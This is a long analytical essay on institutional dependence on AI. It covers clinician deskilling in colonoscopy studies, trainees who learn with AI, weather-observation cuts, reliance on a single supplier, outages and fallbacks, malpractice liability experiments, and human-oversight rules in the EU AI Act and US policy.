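When monitoring shows that a system has got worse, an institution can act on the result only if it can still do the work another way. This is usually easy in the first months, because staff have not had time to forget how to work without the system. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried a polyp detector for three months, found no more adenomas with it than without it, and stopped using it (Zhou, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025).

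An institution can come to depend on AI without anyone deciding that it should, because returning to work without it gets harder each year. Staff lose practice, new doctors may never learn to work unaided, managers cut jobs, and the institution switches off the older system to save money.

### Two studies of unaided colonoscopy

Deskilling is the loss of a professional's unaided ability after regular use of an automated aid. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the software was on. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The 19 doctors had each done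 over 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

Before the AI software was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients examined on days when the software was off. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* quotes Omer Ahmad of University College London, who was not involved in the study, calling it "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling.

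A prospective trial in Norway found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The trial counted examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so the different results do not come from opposing groups of researchers.

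| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, inexperienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Finding counted | any adenoma or cancer | polyp of 5 mm or more | polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| AI in use, software on | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| AI in use, software off | 22.4% | not measured | not measured |
| After AI was removed | not measured | 27.2% | 36.3% |

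#### Doubts about the Polish result

The Polish patients examined after the centres introduced the software may have differed from those examined before. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies nearly doubled. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. The researchers could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, because it was missing for 37% of patients. They also had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which Zhou considers an important gap.

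The detection rate with the software switched on also suggests that the patients changed. It was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had managed alone a few months earlier, although the difference could be chance. If it was not, either the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation and suggest that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors working without it in those trials had already lost some skill. A mixture of the two explanations seems at least as likely.

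The fall was also uneven. Five of the 19 doctors were women, and their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall figure would have been 26.4%, so they account for about two-thirds of the fall. The rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest. This could be because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, but that does not easily explain why the rate fell at all four centres.

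*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that neither the number of adenomas found per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The first point is weak, because the number of adenomas fell from 0.54 to 0.43 per examination, about the same proportion as the main result, and the study was too small for that drop to be statistically significant. The second point is stronger, since doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after. But advanced adenomas are mostly large, and a doctor whose attention slips would probably miss small growths first.

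#### Why Norway might differ

The Norwegian trial does not rule out deskilling either. The margin of error for the experienced doctors runs from about 23% to 31%, compared with 28% at the start, so they could have lost as much as five percentage points. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and on average their final examinations came about a year and a half after their first, so improvement from ordinary practice may have hidden a loss of skill. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

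Pedersen and colleagues think timing could explain the difference. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. A doctor used to seeing a box around each polyp may do badly on the first day without AI but recover within weeks. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to a hospital whose software suddenly fails, and the Norwegian result to one that ends its software contract.

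A Japanese study makes this explanation less certain. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 doctors who worked both with and without AI over three years. On examinations without AI, doctors with high detection rates kept improving and the others showed no significant change. Working both ways did not visibly harm their skills, though other improvements over the three years could have offset a loss.

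The two studies also measured different outcomes. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian trial excluded growths its doctors judged to be under five millimetres. If AI makes doctors careless only about tiny growths, both results could be right, and the loss would matter less to patients than the Polish figures suggest.

AI gave the experienced Norwegian doctors no measurable benefit even while it was on, perhaps because their experience led them to pay it little attention. Doctors who never relied on a tool have no reason to lose skill by using it.

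#### What a decisive trial would need

Budzyń and colleagues called their work hypothesis-generating in a later reply to critics, and Sánchez also treats it as a signal that still needs confirming. In the study, Budzyń's team called for randomised crossover trials, in which groups of doctors take turns using AI, but any skill lost in the first half of such a trial could carry over into the second. A simpler design would randomly give AI to half the doctors for a year and then have everyone work without it for several months. The doctors who never had AI would show how much detection changes for other reasons.

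The trial would need to test the doctors on the first days without AI and again months later, record how long they spend looking, and have pathologists confirm what they remove. It would also need about 820 colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. Detecting a fall from 28% to 25% would take about 3,400 in each group, and more once researchers account for the similarity among each doctor's results.

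### Doctors who train with AI

Trainees who rely on AI may never develop the skills that an experienced doctor could lose. *AI In Dental Education* uses the term "never skilled" for graduates who finish their training without learning to reason independently, because they repeatedly relied on AI to do it for them.

Performance with AI is a poor guide to what a trainee has learned. *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* summarises a French study of eight trainee radiologists reading chest X-rays. With AI, their sensitivity rose from 43% to 53% and their specificity from 90% to 94%. When the AI was removed, they returned to their starting level, so they had neither lost skill nor learned anything that lasted.

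There is some evidence of harm outside medicine. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants solved problems, and one group could use AI for the first 12. That group did better than the others while it had AI, but on the last three problems, without AI, it solved fewer and gave up more often. More people dropped out of the comparison group, which may have left it with stronger participants, so the researchers tested this in further experiments. A few minutes of problem-solving is also very different from five years of medical training.

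The most encouraging medical result comes from Kraków. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examines the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each of six newly trained doctors performed without AI. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the three who had trained without it. They also spent about a minute longer examining the bowel, perhaps because the software's frequent alerts had taught them to be thorough. But each group had only three doctors, and the analysis ignores this by treating the study as a comparison of 6,000 patients. The paper cites detection rates among trainees ranging from 14% to 36%, so one gifted doctor could account for the gap.

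Other studies are small or short. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* reports a study in which 12 trainees learned to classify breast ultrasound images. On a later test, those who learned with software scored 52, those whom an expert taught in person scored 54, and those who studied alone scored 38. Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, randomly assigned 79 students to an hour's teaching on tooth decay in X-rays, with or without AI. Neither group improved. The researchers conclude that AI training did not impair unaided reading, but one hour of any training is unlikely to impair it.

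In *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026) report that doctors in Montreal got better over time at judging a polyp's type when they used AI. The odds of a right answer rose by 3.4% a month with AI and by 1.1% a month without it, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Because the improvement was in answers given with AI, the doctors may have learned when to accept its suggestions rather than learned from it how to judge polyps themselves.

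These findings make it hard for training programmes to decide when trainees should start using AI. In Norway, only the inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, so Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving it to trainees first. But *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that trainees should perhaps not have AI in clinical care until they are competent without it. Giving trainees AI first is better for today's patients. Making them wait may be better for patients who see the same doctors in ten years, though nobody has shown that it is.

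A training programme could have trainees examine a section of bowel unaided and only then see what the software had marked. The patient would still get the benefit of the AI, and the trainee would find out what she missed. To check whether this had worked, the programme would also have to test trainees without AI before they qualify.

### When a lost skill no longer matters

Few doctors today could do by hand the calculations that a scanner does, and patients are no worse off. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument. They write that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other things. A doctor who no longer has to scan every frame for polyps may look more carefully behind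 the folds of the bowel, where the software can mark polyps only if the doctor brings them into the camera's view. They call this skill reallocation and compare it with calculators and autopilots.

How often the tool is missing makes a large difference. If AI raises detection by G points when it is on, and doctors are D points worse than they used to be when it is off, patients still gain on average as long as the share of examinations without AI is below

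G ÷ (G + D)

If the software adds four points when it works, about the gain in the US veterans' hospitals, and doctors score six points lower when it fails, as in Poland, it can fail on up to 40% of days before a hospital's average drops below its level before the software. If it fails on only 1% of days, the loss would barely change the average.

But on the Polish centres' figures, there was no gain to offset the loss, because detection with the software on was lower than it had been before anyone used it. Van de Sande and colleagues say the study shows that doctors are already reallocating their attention, but nobody measured where that attention went. In another letter in the same issue, Levartovsky and Kopylov point to an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when software marked polyps, which suggests that they were waiting for the marks instead of searching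 more widely.

People must also not need the lost skill to catch the tool's mistakes. A cashier who cannot do long division can still tell that £4,000 is the wrong price for a sandwich, but a doctor who can no longer recognise a flat, pale polyp cannot tell when the software has missed one. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry particularly about serrated polyps, which are hard to see and can turn into cancer. The Polish study did not count most serrated polyps.

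Pilots who rely on automation may lose mental skills before manual ones. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and noticing when an instrument had failed. If doctors are similar, they may still be able to steer a medical instrument long after they have become worse at noticing what is on the screen.

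van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation is safe only if institutions preserve the skills that people need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend regular periods with the AI off and separate records of how well staff do with and without it. A single doctor's record will not say much. With 100 unaided examinations a year and a detection rate of 40%, the standard error is about five percentage points. A department of 20 such doctors could measure its joint rate to within about one point, which is enough to notice a fall like Poland's.

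### Weather forecasts without enough weather data

A weather service can also lose the observations that AI and physics-based forecasts both start from. Balloons measure temperature, humidity and wind from the ground to a height of about 30 kilometres. Buoys record pressure and wind over the sea, where there are few other instruments. Satellites supply most of the data, but they infer temperature and humidity from radiation, and weather centres use balloon readings to check and correct those estimates.

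Good AI forecasts can make observing instruments look like an expense that a weather service no longer needs. A forecast takes very little computing, but the observations it depends on require ships, satellites and staff to launch weather balloons.

The United States has cut some of its weather observations. In early 2025 the National Weather Service lost several hundred employees to dismissals and early retirement. It then stopped launching weather balloons at a few sites, including Kotzebue in Alaska, and cut launches from two a day to one at several others. That summer, the Defense Department announced that it would stop distributing data from a set of ageing military satellites whose microwave sensors can detect a hurricane's core through its clouds. After forecasters protested, it agreed to continue until September 2026, when the programme was due to end, unless the instruments failed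 first.

The Weather Service denies that its forecasts are missing data. In 2025 its parent agency, NOAA, said that the military satellites were one source among many and that its other instruments could provide what forecasters needed. Other microwave satellites do exist, but the models get an estimate for every point on the map even when observations are missing, because the physics-based model fills any gap with its own earlier forecast. A complete map is therefore not evidence of complete data, and the estimate for a gap over Alaska may be less accurate.

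Experiments show that large losses of data make weather forecasts worse. McNally and colleagues (2014) at the European weather centre, ECMWF, re-ran the forecasts for Hurricane Sandy, which hit New Jersey in 2012, without data from polar-orbiting satellites. Four or five days ahead, the model no longer gave useful warning of the landfall. In 2020, when the pandemic grounded most airliners, ECMWF reported that removing all aircraft measurements in tests had raised errors in short-range forecasts of wind and temperature at cruising height by up to 15%.

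The American cuts are much smaller than the data losses behind those figures, so the figures do not measure the cuts' effect. A dozen missing balloons probably change the national average for forecast accuracy too little to distinguish from chance variation between seasons, but they could still seriously affect the forecast for one storm in a region with few other instruments. The main American physics-based model predicted Atlantic hurricane tracks badly in 2025, but the cuts are unlikely to be the main reason, because the European model uses most of the same observations and did better. A weather centre could settle the question with ECMWF's method, by rerunning a past season's forecasts with particular data restored or withheld and comparing the results. This works for both AI and physics-based models.

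AI forecasting may eventually depend less on the physics-based models. Aardvark Weather (Allen and colleagues, 2025) makes a forecast directly from observations, without a physics-based model to prepare them. Its developers still trained it on a reanalysis produced by such a model. A service that relied on a system like this would depend even more on its instruments, since it would have no physics-based estimate to use where readings are missing.

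Physics-based models are hard to bring back once a forecasting service has retired them. They need a supercomputer, people who know the code, and constant updates as satellites are launched and shut down. A service that closed its model to save money might need years to rebuild it, and would learn that it needed the model only after its AI forecasts had failed.

### One supplier, many institutions

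An error in software used by a hundred hospitals can affect patients at all of them at once, which would seldom happen if each hospital used different software. Sharing software is already common, since most US hospitals with predictive AI use models from the company that supplies their patient record software.

In a second 2021 study of Epic's sepsis model, Wong and colleagues looked at 24 hospitals in four health systems. In the three weeks after the first COVID-19 cases, daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals had far fewer patients. The cause was a change in patients that affected the model at every hospital, rather than a fault at one site. Staff had to deal with more alerts when they had the least time for them.

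Sharing a supplier also weakens second opinions. If two programs each miss 10% of cancers independently, only 1% will get past both. If a patient with cancer takes her scan to a second hospital that uses the same program, the chance that both hospitals miss it is still 10%, and two clear results may reassure her doctors more than they should. In practice, different programs often miss the same difficult cancers, so a second one helps less than in this example.

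Sharing a supplier also has advantages, because the supplier can pool results and, when one customer finds a fault, correct it for all of them. A hospital can keep some of the protection that comes from using different methods by having a few staff read scans without the software, or by running another company's program on a sample of scans.

Some of the National Hurricane Center's blended forecasts now include Google DeepMind's model, which makes the Center partly reliant on a private company. Google could change the model, charge for it or stop providing it. The model's code and weights are public, so the Center could in principle run the current version itself, though it would not get later improvements. It could also keep forecasting with its older models, but would predict some storm tracks less accurately.

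### Outages and fallback

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Tully and colleagues (2025) found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals whose networks they could observe. The update was unrelated to AI, but diagnostic software runs on the same computers and networks, so a hospital can lose access to that software even when the software has no fault.

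The harm an outage does depends largely on how managers used the time the software saved. If a breast-screening programme that screens 100,000 women a year had kept only enough radiologists for the reduced workload in the MASAI trial, it would fall behind by nearly 1,800 readings for every week without the software. A four-week outage would leave a backlog of about 7,100 readings, which would take some 32 weeks to clear if everyone worked 10% more. Some of the women waiting would have cancer, and without the software's scores, radiologists would not know which mammograms to read first.

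Emergency agencies are most likely to lose a system when they most need it. A wildfire can burn through the power and data lines that serve the cameras watching it. An earthquake can take down the mobile network that carries alerts about aftershocks. In 2017 Hurricane Maria destroyed the National Weather Service's radar in Puerto Rico. An agency that knows only that its system works 99% of the time could badly overestimate the chance that the system will work in a disaster.

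Some fallbacks also disappear unless someone pays to maintain them. People who see smoke will phone 911 whether or not there are cameras, so California keeps that fallback at no cost. But a county that no longer employs people to read river gauges, or a hospital that no longer has a rule for which scans to read first, has to recreate its fallback during an emergency if its AI system fails.

A drill can show whether the fallback works. A hospital might switch off its stroke alerts for a few hours on a quiet weekday, with a senior doctor watching the queue, and measure how long each urgent scan waits for a specialist. It should repeat the exercise at night, when there are fewer staff. An emergency agency can replay an old flood or fire without the AI's output and have the people who would be on duty decide what to do. If they cannot manage in a rehearsal, the agency needs more staff or a second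 system before it uses the AI for more tasks.

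## Who is responsible when an institution follows the AI

Drills, spare staff and repeat tests cost money, and an institution has more reason to pay for them if it is liable for harm its software causes. Liability also affects how a doctor uses AI advice, because she can be blamed for overriding correct advice or for following wrong advice.

### Doctor, hospital and supplier

A patient who sues for malpractice in the United States or Germany generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach injured them. In both countries, the question is what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). American juries usually decide this after hearing each side's hired experts. German judges rely heavily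 on an independent, court-appointed medical expert.

Suppose software misses a patient's sepsis and she gets antibiotics too late. In the United States, she could have a claim against any of three parties:

- The doctor, if her symptoms would have led a careful doctor to treat her whatever the software showed.
- The hospital, which usually answers for the negligence of doctors it employs. It can also be negligent itself, for instance if it turned on the software without checking that it worked.
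- The supplier, if the software was defective or the supplier failed to warn of a known weakness.

A claim that the hospital failed to test the software would do the most to encourage testing, but it is hard to prove. The patient would have to show that a test would have revealed the problem and that the hospital would then have prevented her injury.

Suppliers often use contracts to protect themselves from liability. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* suggests they should also state in marketing and training that a tool supplements a doctor's own judgement. It cites Sampson v. HeartWise, a case about software for preventing heart disease, in which the court relied on a licence that left the clinic with final responsibility for interpreting scans.

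A supplier's exposure to lawsuits also depends on how the FDA authorized its device. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held in Riegel v. Medtronic that patients mostly cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device with premarket approval. Nearly all AI devices instead went through 510(k) clearance, an easier route that generally does not give suppliers this protection.

The European Union is making it easier to sue software suppliers. A new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not negligence. A court can presume the defect if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove.

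Courts have decided few cases involving AI, and Tacconelli and colleagues note that there are still too few real negligence cases to study. Most malpractice claims end in private settlements, and the rest can take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Doctors disagree about who should be responsible when AI causes harm. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Neither answer includes the hospital, which usually chooses the software.

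### Experiments with mock jurors

Because there are so few verdicts, researchers give invented cases to potential jurors. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) did this with 2,000 American adults in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* Tacconelli's team, which includes all three, repeated the experiment with new American participants and added German adults and German physicians. The physicians stood in for court-appointed experts.

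In the story, chemotherapy harms a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor gave either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and either followed or rejected the advice of the hospital's AI. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

| What the doctor did | 1,202 American adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
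|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Americans rated a doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI supported her choice of dose, whether or not the dose was standard. Giving the standard dose raised her rating by only 0.29 points. German physicians rated a nonstandard dose much higher when the AI had recommended it. These results suggest that following unusual AI advice may give doctors some legal protection, although legal scholars had worried that fear of lawsuits would stop doctors from following it.

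These ratings don't show how a court would rule, however. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants were fairly tolerant even of a doctor who departed from both the AI's advice and standard care. The experiment also used only one case, and its physicians came from four university hospitals and may have had little experience as court experts.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which over 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed something on a scan. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI, compared with half when an AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

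Telling participants about the AI's errors made them more lenient. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half of the participants who weren't told how often the AI's all-clears were wrong sided with the patient, compared with a third of those who were.

Jurors need such figures because they see an unrepresentative sample of a radiologist's decisions. If only 8% of alarms are true, as in the earlier example of a rare disease, a radiologist who dismisses 100 of them is correct in about 92 cases. Only the other eight can lead to a lawsuit over a missed disease, and the software was right in all of those, so it looks more accurate to jurors than it is.

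How a radiologist works with the AI can also affect whether people side with the patient after a missed diagnosis. In a study published in March 2026, 282 people read about the same case, in which a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had flagged. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. When she had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (53%) did. Penn State describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but the counts give 41%.

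The experiment cannot show whether it mattered to jurors that the radiologist looked twice or that she formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Either way, the order that is legally safer for the radiologist takes more time, and hospitals often buy the software to save time. The second reading also didn't help the patient in the story, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times.

### What liability encourages

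A doctor who fears a lawsuit weighs costs against losses differently than her patient does. Suppose a follow-up scan costs $500 and would prevent $50,000 of harm on average if an alarm is true. The scan is worthwhile if the chance of a true alarm is above 1%. The radiologist doesn't pay the $500, but she may have to defend herself in court if she dismisses a true alarm, so almost any chance is enough for her to order the scan. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that the cost of disagreeing with AI is "too high", and that patients suffer anxiety and undergo unnecessary tests as a result.

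Jurors seem less inclined to blame a radiologist for missing something that the AI also missed, particularly if they know that the AI seldom misses anything. Liability may therefore give doctors a reason to accept the software's alarms but less reason to search the scans it passed, where errors of omission occur.

These experiments measured what jurors think, and doctors may not respond this way. Radiologists in the German PRAIM study rejected more than half of the software's alerts, so fear of lawsuits had not made them accept every one. But the incentive to accept alerts may grow as records improve. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions permanently store the AI's findings on the images, where a patient's lawyer can find a mark that the radiologist dismissed.

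### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

Regulators try to prevent such harm by requiring a person to oversee the software. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The supplier must also enable them to remain aware of "automation bias" (European Commission, *Article 14*).

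The trial of doctors trained to use AI in Pakistan suggests that being aware of automation bias may not be enough to resist it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should require only awareness, and criticise its focus on the supplier. A supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how many scans a radiologist must read in an hour.

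Article 26 places some duties on the institution using the system, including assigning oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law firm DLA Piper recommends that institutions also record and analyse every override. A hospital that did so would have much of the data it needs to measure reliance.

#### When the duties apply

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due in August 2026 for emergency dispatch and a year later for medical devices, but amendments in July 2026 postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the new dates:

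- From 2 December 2027, they apply to systems that sort emergency calls, dispatch emergency services or decide which emergency patients to treat first.
- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in regulated products, which include medical devices.

The second date covers most diagnostic AI, because a medical device is high-risk if European device rules require an outside body to assess it. Industry groups wanted only the device rules to cover these products, but the law firm Taylor Wessing explains that lawmakers kept both sets of rules.

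Both dates can apply to the same emergency department. Software that ranks patients by priority without any clinical assessment falls under the first, while software that also diagnoses them is probably a medical device and falls under the second.

Many existing systems will have longer to comply. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a dispatch system on the market before December 2027 has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A public dispatch centre that buys a system in November 2027 could therefore use it for nearly three years before the duties apply.

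The rules for medical devices could change again before they take effect. In December 2025 the Commission proposed applying the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. The Council of the EU reports that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

#### Which disaster systems count

The AI Act does not treat most disaster forecasting as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists examples that fall outside the category, including systems that identify flood-prone areas, model how a wildfire might spread or monitor earthquakes, if they are not meant for deciding where to send emergency services. AI hurricane models, Google's flood forecasts and alerts that tell people to take cover from an earthquake would presumably fall outside it too.

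A system becomes high-risk when its output is closer to a dispatch decision. One of the Commission's examples is a system that predicts how a wildfire will develop and clearly recommends where to send staff, which counts as high-risk even though people make the final decision. Software that listens to emergency calls and helps the call-taker classify them is also high-risk, but software that only transcribes them is not.

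The Commission exempts a very similar wildfire tool from the duties. The tool interprets weather data before a probable emergency and helps an agency decide where to station firefighters. It is exempt because it only prepares an assessment that analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm. But a commander with automation bias may confirm the assessment without much thought, so the exemption depends on careful human review, which Article 14 treats as doubtful.

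### American rules

The FDA exempts decision-support software from device review if a health professional can independently check its advice. Its January 2026 guidance keeps software that gives urgent advice under review, which makes sense because a doctor with minutes to act cannot check much.

A statement that the doctor makes the final decision, together with an explanation of the software's advice, can help keep the software out of FDA review. After an injury, the same statement helps the supplier argue that the doctor was responsible. But it doesn't give the doctor more time to check the advice, and her check may be the only one if the software is exempt from review and the hospital hasn't tested it.

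In April 2025, the White House budget office issued M-25-21, a memorandum that sets rules for US federal agencies' use of AI. Under these rules, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, even if a person oversees those decisions. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained overseers and a way for people to appeal. If a system doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop using it unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

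The memorandum calls for more than a person who can shut a system off, but each agency decides which of its own systems are high-impact. AI that diagnoses patients in veterans' hospitals is clearly high-impact. FEMA's damage-mapping software is harder to classify, because analysts look at the buildings it selects before officials decide who gets help. FEMA could argue that the analysts' judgement is the principal basis for the decision, but a damaged house that the software misses may get no human review. At NOAA, hurricane forecasters write the official forecast themselves, but some of the model blends they start from already include an AI model.

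### Whether overseers notice errors

These rules all give some weight to a person's ability to override the system. But that person can correct an error only if she sees the case, has something to compare the output with, has time to do so and is willing to disagree.

The time needed for checks is easy to overlook because a procedure can require a check without allowing time to do it. Suppose a hospital names one doctor to oversee software that produces 200 results a day, and independently checking each result takes five minutes. Checking them all would take nearly 17 hours. In an eight-hour shift with no other work, she could check 96 and would have to approve the other 104 without checking them properly.

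Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea". Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and similarly concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what such policies expect of them. He proposed requiring agencies to first justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that their form of oversight works.

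Oversight can still work well, as it did in the trial of the cardiology AI. The evidence supports human checks for particular tasks under particular conditions, so a regulator could reasonably ask an institution to show that its overseers catch errors. The institution could test this by occasionally adding old cases that the AI is known to have gotten wrong to the queue and counting how many errors the overseers catch, provided it removes the test cases before anyone treats a patient or sends out a crew because of them.

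### Who takes the blame

Critics object that a required overseer can protect the institution and the supplier more than the patient. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, even if she had little control over what happened.

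A hospital might cut a radiologist's time per scan because it has bought AI, then blame her for not noticing the AI's mistake. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) argues that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. Gitau says all three conditions apply to doctors who classify bone marrow cells, but offers no new data to support the argument.

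Defenders of named responsibility reply that people have little reason to test a system if nobody has to answer for it. A person who knows she will get the blame can demand evidence before she agrees to use it. This is a good argument for naming someone who can delay a purchase, hire more readers or switch the software off. It is a much weaker argument for naming a junior doctor on a night shift, who can do none of these things.

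Liability gives a hospital a financial reason to run a silent trial of an AI system, but only if the hospital expects to pay for enough of the harm the trial would prevent. Suppose a trial costs $100,000 and would prevent $300,000 of harm to patients. A hospital that expects to pay for a fifth of that harm would save $60,000 by running the trial, which is less than the trial costs. It would need to expect to pay for more than a third of the harm to save money. The hospital's share may be too low if courts mainly blame the doctor or if most injured patients never sue.

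Liability can discourage testing. If a hospital measures its software's errors and keeps using the software, a patient's lawyer may be able to use the results as evidence. A hospital that never tested can say it did not know about the errors. Courts could reduce this problem by treating a failure to test as negligent in itself. Lawmakers could also protect honest internal reviews, as many American states already do for hospitals' reviews of medical errors.

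### Disaster warnings

Public agencies have much more protection from lawsuits than hospitals do. Americans can sue the federal government for negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgement. Lawyers call this limit the discretionary function exception. In Brown v. United States, families of fishermen who drowned in a 1980 storm sued because the National Weather Service had not repaired a wind sensor on a buoy. They won at trial, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 1986. A separate exception for misrepresentation has blocked claims over wrong flood forecasts.

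The same reasoning would probably protect an agency that chose the wrong AI model or warning threshold. But the discretionary function exception does not apply when an employee breaks a specific, mandatory rule. If an agency orders its staff to warn residents whenever the chance of a flood passes 10%, they have no discretion to withhold a warning at 15%. An agency that fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to keep its rules vague, although clear rules would make it easier to check how staff use the AI.

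States have their own liability protections. California's Emergency Services Act, for example, shields state and local agencies from claims over discretionary decisions in an emergency, including a decision not to act.

Some countries allow criminal prosecution as well as lawsuits. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a civil protection official of manslaughter after an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila, where officials had reassured residents beforehand. An appeals court acquitted the scientists in 2014 but only reduced the official's sentence. Fear of prosecution could push officials to warn too often, because prosecutors rarely charge anyone over a false alarm.

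The National Hurricane Center measures its errors despite its protection from lawsuits, while many hospitals, which are much easier to sue, have not tested most of their models. Seeing results quickly and having official performance targets may therefore encourage testing more than the threat of a lawsuit does.

Private companies do not have a government's immunity, but someone who is harmed may still find it hard to sue one over a warning. In Brandt v. The Weather Channel (1999), the family of a man who drowned on a fishing trip argued that the channel had failed to forecast a storm. A federal court in Florida dismissed the case because a broadcaster had no duty to its viewers to forecast the storm.

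A company that sends alerts to individual phones may be more exposed to liability than a broadcaster. In many American states, someone who takes on the task of protecting others can be liable for doing it carelessly if people rely on that protection. But a person who slept through an earthquake would struggle to show that she had relied on an alert that never came, or that she would have reached safety in the few seconds it might have given her. Governments are better placed than she is to demand evidence from the company, because they can do so before an earthquake and on behalf of everyone who has the phone.
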